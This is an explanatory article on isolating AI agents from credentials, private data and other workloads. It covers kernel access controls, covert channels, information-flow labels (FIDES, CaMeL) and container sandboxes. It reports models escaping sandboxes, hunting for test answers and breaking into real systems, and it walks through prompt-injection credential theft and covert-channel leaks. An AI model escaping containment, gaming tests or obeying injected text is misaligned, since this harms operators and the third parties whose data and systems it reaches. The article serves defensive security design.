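# Sandboxing AI systems: isolation from sensitive data, credentials and other workloads

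## What has to be kept apart

Sandboxing means running a program in an environment that limits which files, networks, devices and system functions it can use. Operating systems, web browsers and cloud providers have long used sandboxes for code they don't fully trust. AI has made sandboxes more widely needed, because an AI agent (a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to act over many steps) writes and runs code, often on a machine that also holds passwords, private records and other people's programs.

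A company might ask a coding agent to find out why its weekly sales report takes an hour to run. The agent works on a rented server that also holds a database of customers' names and addresses. A configuration file on the server contains a cloud token, a string of characters that gives whoever presents it control of the company's cloud account. The hosting provider also uses the server to run programs for another tenant, a separate organisation that shares the hardware. To fix the report, the agent needs the source code, a way to run tests and perhaps some made-up sales figures, but it doesn't need access to the customer database, the token or the other tenant's programs.

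The database, the token and the neighbour's job need somewhat different kinds of protection. The agent might read or change records in the database. A token can do harm even if nobody copies it, because any program that can use it can delete backups or open other databases with the company's authority. The neighbour's job may leak information even if the agent can't open any of its files, because the two programs share a processor and memory and each can slow the other down.

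### The parts of an AI system

An AI agent usually has four parts, often on separate machines, although it looks like one program to the user. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are held in the memory of accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips). An inference server runs text through the weights and returns new text, often for many customers at once. If the new text includes a request to run a command, a relaying program (which developers call a harness, a scaffold or an agent loop) passes the request to the execution environment and adds the result to the text for the model's next turn. The execution environment runs the command and has a file system, a command line and some installed software.

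A sandbox usually encloses only the execution environment. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, similarly defines tool sandboxing as the platform providing an isolated environment where a tool can operate without affecting the broader system. The phrase "a model in a sandbox" is therefore a little misleading, because the weights and the inference server are elsewhere and need their own protection. The sandbox limits only what the model's commands can do, and it can't retrieve data that has already left. If a test prints fifty customer records, the program that relays results to the model will send those records to the inference server, as it does with every other result.

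Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes two choices about where to put the relaying program. In the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, it ran inside the same virtual machine as the commands. Any failure during the machine's startup made the whole product unusable, so the engineers moved the relaying program out and left code execution inside. They judged that this weakened security only minimally, since the virtual machine still limited the files and networks the code could reach. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unprotected. The most important question is therefore whether any part of the system can grant exceptions.

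### Kernels, monitors and the trusted computing base

A process is a running program with its own memory. When the coding agent runs its tests, the test program is one process and the neighbour's job is another. Neither can operate the disk or the network card directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls both devices, and a process must request access through a system call. To read the customer database, for example, the test program makes a system call to open the file. The kernel checks the process's identity against the file's permissions and either grants access or returns an error.

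A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. A hypervisor runs several of them on one host (the physical machine) and keeps them apart. If the agent's commands run in a virtual machine, their system calls go to the inner kernel, which cannot access the host's files, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Containers, which are lighter, are groups of processes that share the host's kernel and have a restricted view of the system. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug in one container therefore affects all of them.

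Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its task requires. A coding agent, for example, should be able to change files in only one code repository. If it needs the layout of the customer table, developers can give it the column names without the customer records. The principle also makes agents easier to deploy. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to the live system.

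A reference monitor checks every attempted access against the access rules. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, the computer scientist James Anderson set three conditions for it: it must run on every access, the programs it governs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely. If the company protects its database with a script that inspects each of the agent's commands before they run, the script fails the first condition if the agent can start a program that opens the database directly, and the second if the agent can edit the script.

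The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. For a container on the rented server, this includes the processor, the entire host kernel and the software that sets up the container. It also includes the configuration, which is easy to forget. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had found no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox tooling during an evaluation to reach forbidden outside resources. The company did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which compromised outside systems. New components are another weak point. Across its products, Anthropic found that the established hypervisors and system-call filters held up, while a network proxy its own engineers had written failed.

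### Errors, injected instructions and deliberate search

In security engineering, a threat model describes what might go wrong and by what means. The mildest one is an agent that simply makes mistakes. For example, a coding agent might run a clean-up script after its tests that points at the live database and deletes the customer table. Ordinary file permissions would prevent this. Better models make fewer such errors, but they are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. Anthropic has seen Claude "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, and look through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

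In a prompt injection attack, text that an AI system reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The text might be a few lines in the documentation of a software package that a coding agent installs. The attacker can then use the agent's access rights without breaking into anything. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in around 5–6% of cases after a hundred adaptive attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. The instructions can also arrive through an honest user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's filters look for departures from what the user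 wants, but in this exercise the user appeared to have requested the transfer.

The most demanding threat model is a capable agent that searches for gaps in its isolation. It lists the files it can see, tests what traffic the network allows and looks for software with known flaws, so isolation that depends on gaps going unnoticed offers little protection. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a mild version of this. Its researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of their sandboxes, cut off external network access apart from the internal proxies that connected it to language models, and prompted it to learn as much as it could about its deployment. Without having to break any of the sandbox's protections, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline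 of research activity.

The researchers had asked for that search, but models also go outside unasked. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios where the sandbox was deliberately weakened and something useful was left outside it. Agents have also done this against real targets. In the best-known case, OpenAI's cyber evaluation of July 2026, agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

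Building a product for just one threat model is difficult because a single session can move between several. An agent that opens the wrong folder by mistake, for instance, may find an injected instruction there. This is the main argument for limits in the environment, which work whatever the cause of the problem. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox, so no careless user, inventive model or attacker can take them out. The argument against building everything for the most capable adversary is that stronger isolation takes more computing time and engineering and makes the agent less useful.

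### Why an instruction enforces nothing

Operators often write a sentence such as "you have no internet access" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The sentence changes which outputs the model is likely to produce, but it has no effect on the kernel, which handles network connections. If a command opens a network connection and the machine has a route to the internet, the data still leaves the machine.

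An instruction telling a model that it has no internet access can be false. In a September 2026 assessment of several incidents in its cybersecurity testing, Anthropic reported that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models got into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's first account in July, Claude did not deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of these cases. The instruction may have made things worse, because a model that believes the instruction has a reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

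Instructions still help. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that describing the sandbox in the system prompt and adding six rules cut attempts to go outside it in the Siren tests by 68% to 96%. The rules forbade, among other things, reading the host's files and using credentials unrelated to the task, and told the model to stop and report if something was missing. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), put the remaining rate at about 2% or less. This is a large improvement, but it is a change in what the model tends to do under those test conditions and doesn't limit what the model might do after reading an attacker's text.

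Human approval is also a weak safeguard. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky step, and they approved roughly 93% of the requests, paying less attention as the requests piled up. To enforce "no internet access", the operator has to remove the sandbox's network connection or block traffic at a point the agent can't change. The operator should still tell the agent that it has no internet access, since this is now true and saves the agent from attempts that can't succeed.

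### Lampson's confinement problem

Even when access rules limit the coding agent to files the company has granted, some of those files may be confidential. The company wants to know that their contents won't reach anyone else. Lampson raised this problem for commercial software in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs a program someone else wrote, which Lampson calls a service, and has to give it private data to work on. Access rules can protect everything else the customer owns, but the service may still send the data it received to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

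He sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is any place where the system keeps information that the service can write and an outside program can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. A less obvious example occurs on systems that refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can signal by holding a file open or closing it, and an outside program can detect the signal by trying to open the file for writing, even though the service never writes to the file.

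Legitimate channels are the outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, because the service's owner must receive a copy and the amount charged can encode information about the customer's data. A strict format for bills can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are effects that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the machine can detect the changes in speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect isn't zero. Later writers extended the term to hidden storage channels such as file locks. Today it generally covers any means of communication between cooperating parties that the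 system was not designed to provide and that its policy forbids. In a side channel, the victim doesn't cooperate. An observer learns something secret from, for example, how long the victim's program takes to run.

The same kinds of leak are possible on the rented server. The agent could leave data in a temporary folder that the neighbour's job can read, or signal by varying its load on the shared processor. Its legitimate channel is the code it delivers, and a change of several hundred lines can hide far more data than a bill can, in ways a reviewer would not spot. Lampson worried about leaks to the service's author, whereas an agent could leak data to whoever planted an injected instruction, or to another agent.

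Lampson's remedies begin with a requirement that the confined program have no memory from one call to the next. Agents increasingly violate this requirement. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, its files last for one session, but other agents keep notes and working folders, and Anthropic warns that an injection saved there loads again each time the agent starts. If a program without memory also made no calls to other programs, that total isolation would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical because even reading from a disk involves the supervisor (roughly, the kernel). He therefore allowed calls to programs that are either confined themselves or trusted not to leak. He proposed masking for the legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller determines everything the program puts into them. The supervisor has to enforce this, for instance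 by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Where that is too inefficient, the caller can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of the trusted computing base working properly, so fixing bugs won't remove it. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by the security researcher Steven Lipner. He concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with minimal loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. His conclusion about legitimate channels looks too optimistic for agents, whose legitimate output is free text and code.

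Early writers on AI safety took over Lampson's problem almost unchanged. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a "leakproof" setting for studying machines more intelligent than people and recognised that a setting with no output would be useless. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, surveyed what a container for testing AI at or above human level would require. It argued that such a system might have incentives to tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. Persuasion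 is a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, and no kernel or hypervisor can close it, because the operators have to read the output for the test to be useful. Both papers concerned machines that did not yet exist and offered little evidence on how one would behave. They also assumed a sealed environment with a narrow output channel, while a coding agent starts with a repository, downloaded packages and colleagues who run what it writes.

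## Mandatory access control and data labels

An operating system may or may not let owners decide who can access their files. Under discretionary access control it does, and any program an owner starts has all the owner's rights. Suppose a developer starts the coding agent from her own account on the rented server, where she has set the configuration file that holds the cloud token so that only her account can read it. The agent can read the file too, because the kernel only checks which account a process belongs to. The agent could also make the file readable to every account on the server, since its owner is allowed to do that.

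Giving the agent its own account is better, because it can then open only what other people share with it. But the agent can still pass on what it reads. If a colleague gives it read access to the customer table, for example, it can copy the records into a new file and, as the file's owner, share them with anyone.

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the rules, and the programs and users they govern can't change them. A rule might forbid any process labelled as an agent from opening any file labelled as a credential, regardless of who owns the file or who started the process. The technical documentation of AppArmor, a Linux security module, describes its restrictions as mandatory in this sense. They don't depend on identity, group membership or ownership, and they apply even to processes with superuser privileges, which can override ordinary file permissions. The drawback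 is that a developer with a good reason to share a file with the agent has to ask the administrator.

### The Bell–LaPadula rules

The best-known mandatory rules come from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who formalised the US Department of Defense's policy for classified documents in 1973. Their model gives a security level L to every subject s (a running program, for instance) and every object o (such as a file). Two rules then apply:

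- s may read o if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- s may write o if L(o) ≥ L(s).

Ordinary permissions stay in force, so an access has to satisfy them as well.

Take two levels, public and secret, with secret the higher. The customer database is a secret file. A network socket, the endpoint through which a program sends and receives data, is public if it leads to the internet. An agent at the secret level may read the file, because secret ≥ secret, but it may not write to the socket, because that would require public ≥ secret. An agent at the public level may write to the socket but can't read the file. No level permits both. To carry records from the file to the socket, the agent would need

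L(socket) ≥ L(agent) ≥ L(file),

which implies public ≥ secret, and that is false. Adding more programs doesn't help. If the agent leaves the records in a temporary file for a helper program, that file must be secret for the agent to write to it, the helper must be secret to read it, and the helper then can't write to the socket either.

This result holds whether the agent made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or looked for a way out. It covers only data that moves through labelled objects, and the model barely addresses covert channels. The model is also inconvenient because an agent labelled secret can't fetch software packages or documentation from the web. It may read from a public socket, but fetching anything requires sending a request first, and sending counts as writing.

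The two rules protect only secrecy, so a public program may overwrite a secret file that it can't read. A model named after Kenneth Biba protects integrity by reversing the rules, so that a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. A looser version lets the program read less trustworthy data but then lowers the program's own trust level. This is the version relevant to prompt injection, because an agent that has read a stranger's web page would lose the right to change the live database.

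Some information has to move from secret to public, such as a sales total that the company computes from secret records and wants to publish. Bell and LaPadula left this to trusted subjects, which are exempt from the write rule but must first be shown to be trustworthy. Their model has a strict form, in which levels stay fixed while the system runs, and a weaker form, in which a program can start at a low level and rise as it needs more access. Designers of AI agents have mostly followed the weaker form.

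### SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock

SELinux, a security module in the Linux kernel, gives every process and file a label that includes a type. It can enforce Bell–LaPadula-style levels, but most policies rely on types. According to a Pearson textbook chapter, SELinux permits no access by default, whatever the user's account, and so has no built-in superuser. Administrators grant access with allow rules. Each rule names the process's type, the object's type, the object's class (such as file or socket) and the permitted operations. For example, a rule might let "agent" processes read and write "source code" files. If no rule lets "agent" processes access "customer data" files, the kernel refuses the access and, according to Red Hat's *SELinux Policy Overview*, logs the attempt.

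The rules refer to labels, not names. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* notes that SELinux rules take the form "processes with this label may run files with that label", not "this program may run that program". Renaming the customer database therefore doesn't give the agent access to it.

AppArmor ties a program to a profile that lists the file paths the program may use. Many administrators find these profiles easier to write, but it's also easier to leave a gap. The Linux kernel documentation's *AppArmor* page states that a task without a profile runs unconfined, with only the ordinary discretionary permissions. If the administrator forgets to write a profile that covers the agent's shell, the agent has the developer's full rights.

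Both modules depend on an administrator. With Landlock, a newer module, any process can restrict itself without special privileges. In the procedure that *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes, a launcher program first lists the kinds of action to control, such as writing files or opening connections, which the kernel will refuse by default. The launcher then adds exceptions, for example reading and running programs under the system folder /usr, writing in the repository and connecting on one network port. Finally, it gives up the ability to gain further privileges, applies the rules to itself and starts the agent. After that, nothing can lift the restrictions. Every program the agent starts inherits them and can only add more, up to a limit of sixteen layers. Landlock also stops these programs from using the kernel's debugging interface to take control of a less restricted process, which would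 be an easy way around the rules.

Landlock isn't strictly mandatory access control, because the launcher chooses the rules and doesn't need an administrator. The rules still bind the agent as mandatory ones would, provided that the launcher applies them before the agent's first command. They protect much less if the agent can get a program outside the sandbox to run commands for it.

Landlock also covers less than a full SELinux policy can. The network rules Salaün describes cover only TCP port numbers, so an agent allowed to use port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic, can connect to any server that listens on it. The Linux kernel documentation for a later release describes additional rules for UDP, the other main transport protocol, and for sockets that local programs reach through a file name. As of March 2026, Landlock still couldn't stop a process from looking up a file's size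 and date.

### One file request through the checks

Suppose an agent writes a test script that tries to read the customer database on a server running SELinux, and the launcher has applied Landlock. The kernel follows the file's path folder by folder and makes the discretionary check first. This check passes because the script runs under the developer's account, which has permission to read the database.

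Next, SELinux looks up the pair of labels, "agent" for the process and "customer data" for the file, first in a cache of recent decisions and then, if the pair isn't there, in the full policy. It finds no rule allowing the access, so the kernel logs the denial and returns an error to the script. The agent sees "permission denied" in the script's output.

Suppose somebody restored the database from a backup and mislabelled it "source code". SELinux would allow the request. Landlock then checks whether its rules grant read access to the file or to a folder above it. If several layers of rules are in force, each must grant access. The launcher made exceptions only for the repository and /usr, so Landlock denies the request. A file opens only if every mechanism allows it, so one labelling mistake needn't expose the database.

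If all the checks pass, the script receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Landlock doesn't check again when the script reads through that number, and its rules don't affect files that a process opened before restricting itself. If the launcher had the customer database open and passed the descriptor to the agent, the agent could read the records and Landlock wouldn't block it. Closing such files before the agent starts prevents this.

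### What the rules leave open

These checks don't solve Lampson's confinement problem. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and connect to the internet can send the records out without failing any check. SELinux types can't easily prevent this, because each rule covers only one pair of labels. In the Gentoo Wiki's example, a policy can allow or forbid one process to signal another, but it can't make this depend on whether the other process is reading a file. Similarly, a type rule can't cut off the agent's network access once it has read the database.

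The kernel enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one, and sometimes it enforces only part of what the developer wrote. Because older kernels lack some of Landlock's features, Salaün recommends that programs check which restrictions the kernel supports and apply only those. Partial protection is better than none, but a developer who tested an agent's network limits on a new kernel may later run the agent on an older one that doesn't enforce them, and get no warning.

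An attacker who takes over the kernel can ignore the rules, because the kernel keeps them in its own memory. Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) reports that tests exercised 91.1% of the Landlock module's 2,152 lines, but Landlock also depends on the rest of the kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

### Labels on what a model reads

Information-flow control tries to close the first of these gaps by tracking data after a program has read it. Each piece of data has a label, and anything computed from it gets a label at least as restrictive. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the messages between a model and its tools.

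The labels have two parts. The confidentiality part either marks the data as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. The integrity part records whether the data is trusted or whether an outsider could have written it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. For example, if developers and contractors may read the source code, and developers and the support team may read the customer table, only developers may read a report that draws on both. For integrity, one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted.

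In ordinary software, a tracking tool can often see which inputs went into which output. In a language model, any word of the context (the text the model receives) can influence any word of the answer, and nobody can reliably tell from outside which words did. The safe rule is that the output takes the join of every label in the context:

L(output) = L(m₁) ⊔ L(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(mₙ),

where m₁ to mₙ are the messages so far and ⊔ denotes the join. This label can only become more restrictive as the conversation goes on. If the coding agent reads one customer record and one public web page, everything it writes afterwards is both secret and untrusted. It may no longer post to a public site because of the record, nor change the live database because of the web page, even if the next step has nothing to do with either.

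Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in a simulator, varying the number of agents, the connections between them and the distribution of tools. Features of the network had correlations of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness. Better layouts reduced the loss but could not remove it, and the paper concludes that agents also need ways of lowering labels. A simulator can't show how real users would experience the loss, but the direction of the result follows from the formula, since a join never lowers a label.

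### CaMeL: planning before reading

If the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text, its context stays trusted. The programmer Simon Willison proposed such a design in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes it as a privileged model that has the tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads this data without access to tools.

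CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the pattern into a complete system. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the sales report to whoever requested it in last week's meeting notes. The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, extracts the requester's address, opens the report and sends it to that address. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address in the required format. The interpreter stores the address as a variable without showing it to the privileged model, and records where it came from. Before sending the email, it checks that record against a policy, which might block an address from an untrusted document or require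 the user to confirm it.

An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before anything read the notes. The attacker can still change the value a step returns, in this case the address, so the interpreter has to track each value's origin and check the policy.

However, planning in advance requires an exact description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model must write a program that handles a tool's output before it has used the tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the default tool descriptions in its two benchmarks lacked this information and that performance was poor until the researchers added it. The paper describes adding it as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

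Graphical interfaces are harder to plan for, because the next screen may hold almost anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop. The main version's plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for CaMeL on a standard benchmark of office tasks. The desktop plans had about 40 branches each, compared with about 4, and 24 of the 40 depended on a model's interpretation of the screen. With so many branches, an attacker who controls what appears on the screen may be able to steer the program into an existing branch that serves the attack, without adding a step.

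### FIDES: hiding data as it arrives

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, kept the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, and changed what the model gets to see. Their system, FIDES, works as follows:

1. A tool returns its result with a label on each field. The body of an email from outside, for example, is untrusted, while the date that the mail server added may be trusted.
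2. FIDES compares each label with the current label of the model's context. Fields that wouldn't make the context more restricted go to the model as usual. FIDES stores the others in memory and gives the model only the name of a variable.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. FIDES inserts the real value, with its label, just before the call.
4. FIDES checks the call against the policy. To send a message, it might require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted text, but accept an untrusted message body. For confidential data, it requires that every recipient be among the permitted readers.
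5. If the model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can put a question to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable. It can also open a variable directly, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

Some tasks require this last step. A user might ask the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model then needs to know whether there is a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and include that type in the answer's label. An untrusted yes or no gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, so the policy may accept it where it would refuse untrusted free text. The planning model opens the answer and, if it's yes, has the quarantined model extract the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A malicious email could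 still create a false appointment, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox.

FIDES tracks data only when it moves directly. If an agent looks up whether a customer is in debt and then calls one of two publicly visible tools depending on the answer, an observer who sees which tool ran can learn the answer, even though the agent never sent it anywhere. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property, noninterference, under which secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. They rejected it because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

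### The results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker uses hidden text to try to make the agent do something for them. The researchers paired every user task with all the injection tasks in the same setting, assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had, and averaged the results over five runs. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. They compared FIDES with a basic agent, which reads every tool result, and a "variable passing" agent, which hides untrusted data in variables and can't look inside them. All the figures in the table are for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The task columns give the percentage of tasks completed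 without an attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Variable passing | on | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 0 |
| FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the basic agent, so the argument for using FIDES depends on how many tasks it can still complete. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, compared with 20 for the best defence without labels, which removes unnecessary tools before the agent starts.

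The zeros are the researchers' own counts after a manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 3 successes against FIDES with the checks on. The review excluded attacks that the policy had blocked but the benchmark counted anyway, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that changed the text of an answer without affecting the agent's actions. A falsified summary can harm the person who relies on it, and the researchers don't claim that FIDES prevents this. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers knew where the attacks would appear. In a real company, a field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through. The test also provides little evidence about hiding secrets, since FIDES hid data only for being untrusted and left confidentiality to the policy checks.

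*SecureClaw* (2026) later ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark, covering all 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks (29.9%) and 195 of those under attack (31.0%). The paper's own system, which keeps the usual step-by-step loop, completed 59 ordinary tasks and 356 under attack, but didn't stop every attack. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, and CaMeL's performance depends heavily on details such as the tool descriptions, so the figures may understate what CaMeL can do.

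### Do labels cost too much?

The usual objection to labels is that a company wouldn't accept an agent that fails half its tasks, and the GPT-4o results seem to support this. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected basic agent completed 84% of the tasks, while FIDES completed 50% with its policy checks on. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, is relative to a basic agent with the same checks, which completed 42%.

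FIDES lost about 24 of the 34 percentage points even without enforcing any policy. GPT-4o confused variable names, made unnecessary calls and often failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The policy checks accounted for the other 10 or 11 points. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, FIDES without the checks came within 6.3 points of the basic agent. Much of the loss was therefore due to weak models, and both models are now old. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports something similar for its system, ELBA. With the policies switched off, ELBA still failed some tasks, mostly because the model refused to do them.

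The remaining loss of usefulness is concentrated in tasks where the next action depends on what an untrusted text contains. Costa and colleagues put 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in this group, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks by design. A better model won't change this, because a genuine bill and a forged one can have the same label, and someone has to decide whether to trust the document.

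Several systems from 2026 try to reduce this drawback. ELBA lets the model that reads untrusted text also use tools, and relies on the labels to restrict which ones. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the checks into a programming language's type system, so that a compiler checks the agent's code before it runs. Its system, TACIT, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with the same models, without a separate planner or a special interpreter. One attack counted as a success only because the agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, even though the agent had booked the right hotel.

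Labelling is also a lot of work, and *APPA* (2026) lets a company start before it has labelled all its tools. APPA makes cautious assumptions where labels are missing, so adding them later can permit more actions but never turns a permitted one into a violation. When APPA blocks an action, the model can help choose another way to finish the task, but it can't authorise anything itself.

*Sightline* (2026) targets label creep by estimating which inputs contributed to each tool call and keeping only their labels. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. No attack in the test got past the integrity policy. However, because the labels are now statistical estimates, they lose some of the certainty that made them attractive, and an attacker can look for cases where the estimate is wrong.

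*SPA* (2026) makes the opposite trade-off and keeps labels from one user request to the next, so a note that the agent saved from an untrusted page remains untrusted the following day. Any step inside a conditional branch also takes on the label of the condition. In the example of the customer in debt, both tool calls would therefore count as secret. This would close the leak that FIDES permits but restrict the agent more.

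Another option is to have a person approve the exceptions, although people who see many such requests tend to approve them without careful review. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using better evidence of origin, so that signed documentation or a code change from an authenticated maintainer could receive a less restrictive label without human approval.

The objection is strongest for agents that do open-ended work on material from many strangers. For an agent that sends emails or moves money through a fixed set of tools, it seems worth losing some tasks to get a rule that an attacker can't get past by trying repeatedly. AgentDojo has no programming tasks, so its figures don't show whether the same is true for a coding agent. Such an agent spends much of its time reading other people's packages and error reports, and its main tool is a shell. In Costa and colleagues' scheme,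 a tool's result takes the join of the labels of everything the tool may read, and a shell may read every file that the operating system lets it open. If those files include the customer database, even a list of today's test failures is labelled secret. Using SELinux or Landlock to block the shell's access to the database allows the list to have the same label as the source code.

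## Sandboxes from process limits to virtual machines

The host's kernel enforces SELinux and Landlock, so they protect a customer database only while that kernel is uncompromised. Sandbox designs differ mainly in how much of the kernel the sandboxed code can reach. The four common designs are a process with restricted rights, a container, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program (gVisor is the best-known example), and a microVM, which is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices.

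Opening a file involves different steps in each type of sandbox. Suppose the agent's test script opens report.py, the source code of the slow sales report, and then tries to open the customer database, which it has no reason to read.

### A restricted process

The lightest design runs the script as an ordinary process on the host and limits what the kernel lets it do. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source tool of this kind for developers' own computers. The tool combines Landlock's rules about files with a filter from seccomp, the Linux system-call filtering feature. The filter is a small set of instructions that the kernel runs at the start of every system call, and it can allow the call, refuse it or pass it to another program for a decision.

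When the script opens report.py, the filter receives the number of the system call and its raw arguments. It can't check the file's name, because the script passes only the name's memory address. Filters therefore generally let programs open files and rely on other rules, in this case Landlock's, to restrict which files they can open. Filters are more useful for refusing calls that a test script never needs, such as those that load new code into the kernel. Blocking each of these calls leaves an attacker with less kernel code to search for flaws.

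Sandlock can also send the request to a supervisor, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The supervisor can redirect the script's changes to a separate folder so that the developer can inspect them and keep or discard them. A known weakness of such supervisors is that if one approves a file name and lets the original call continue, another part of the script can change the name in memory before the kernel reads it. Sandlock avoids this by leaving rules about file paths to Landlock. For network connections, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself.

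In the example, Landlock allows access to report.py but not to the database. The script still uses the host's kernel and real file system. The trusted computing base includes that kernel, the supervisor and the program that starts the sandbox. A single flaw in any kernel function that the filter leaves open can break the isolation, and Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from their threat model. They ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a forbidden server, and Sandlock gave the right result each time. The checks show that Sandlock applies its rules as written, but nobody tried to bypass those rules.

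Sandlock does not start on Linux versions before 6.12, where it could apply only some of its restrictions, so the developer can't lose protection without noticing.

### A container

Linux namespaces restrict which files, networks and processes a container can see, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. When the script opens report.py, the host's kernel looks for the name in the container's own file tree, where the operator has put the repository. When the script tries to open the customer database, the kernel searches the same tree and reports that no such file exists. A restricted process would have received "permission denied", revealing that something was there.

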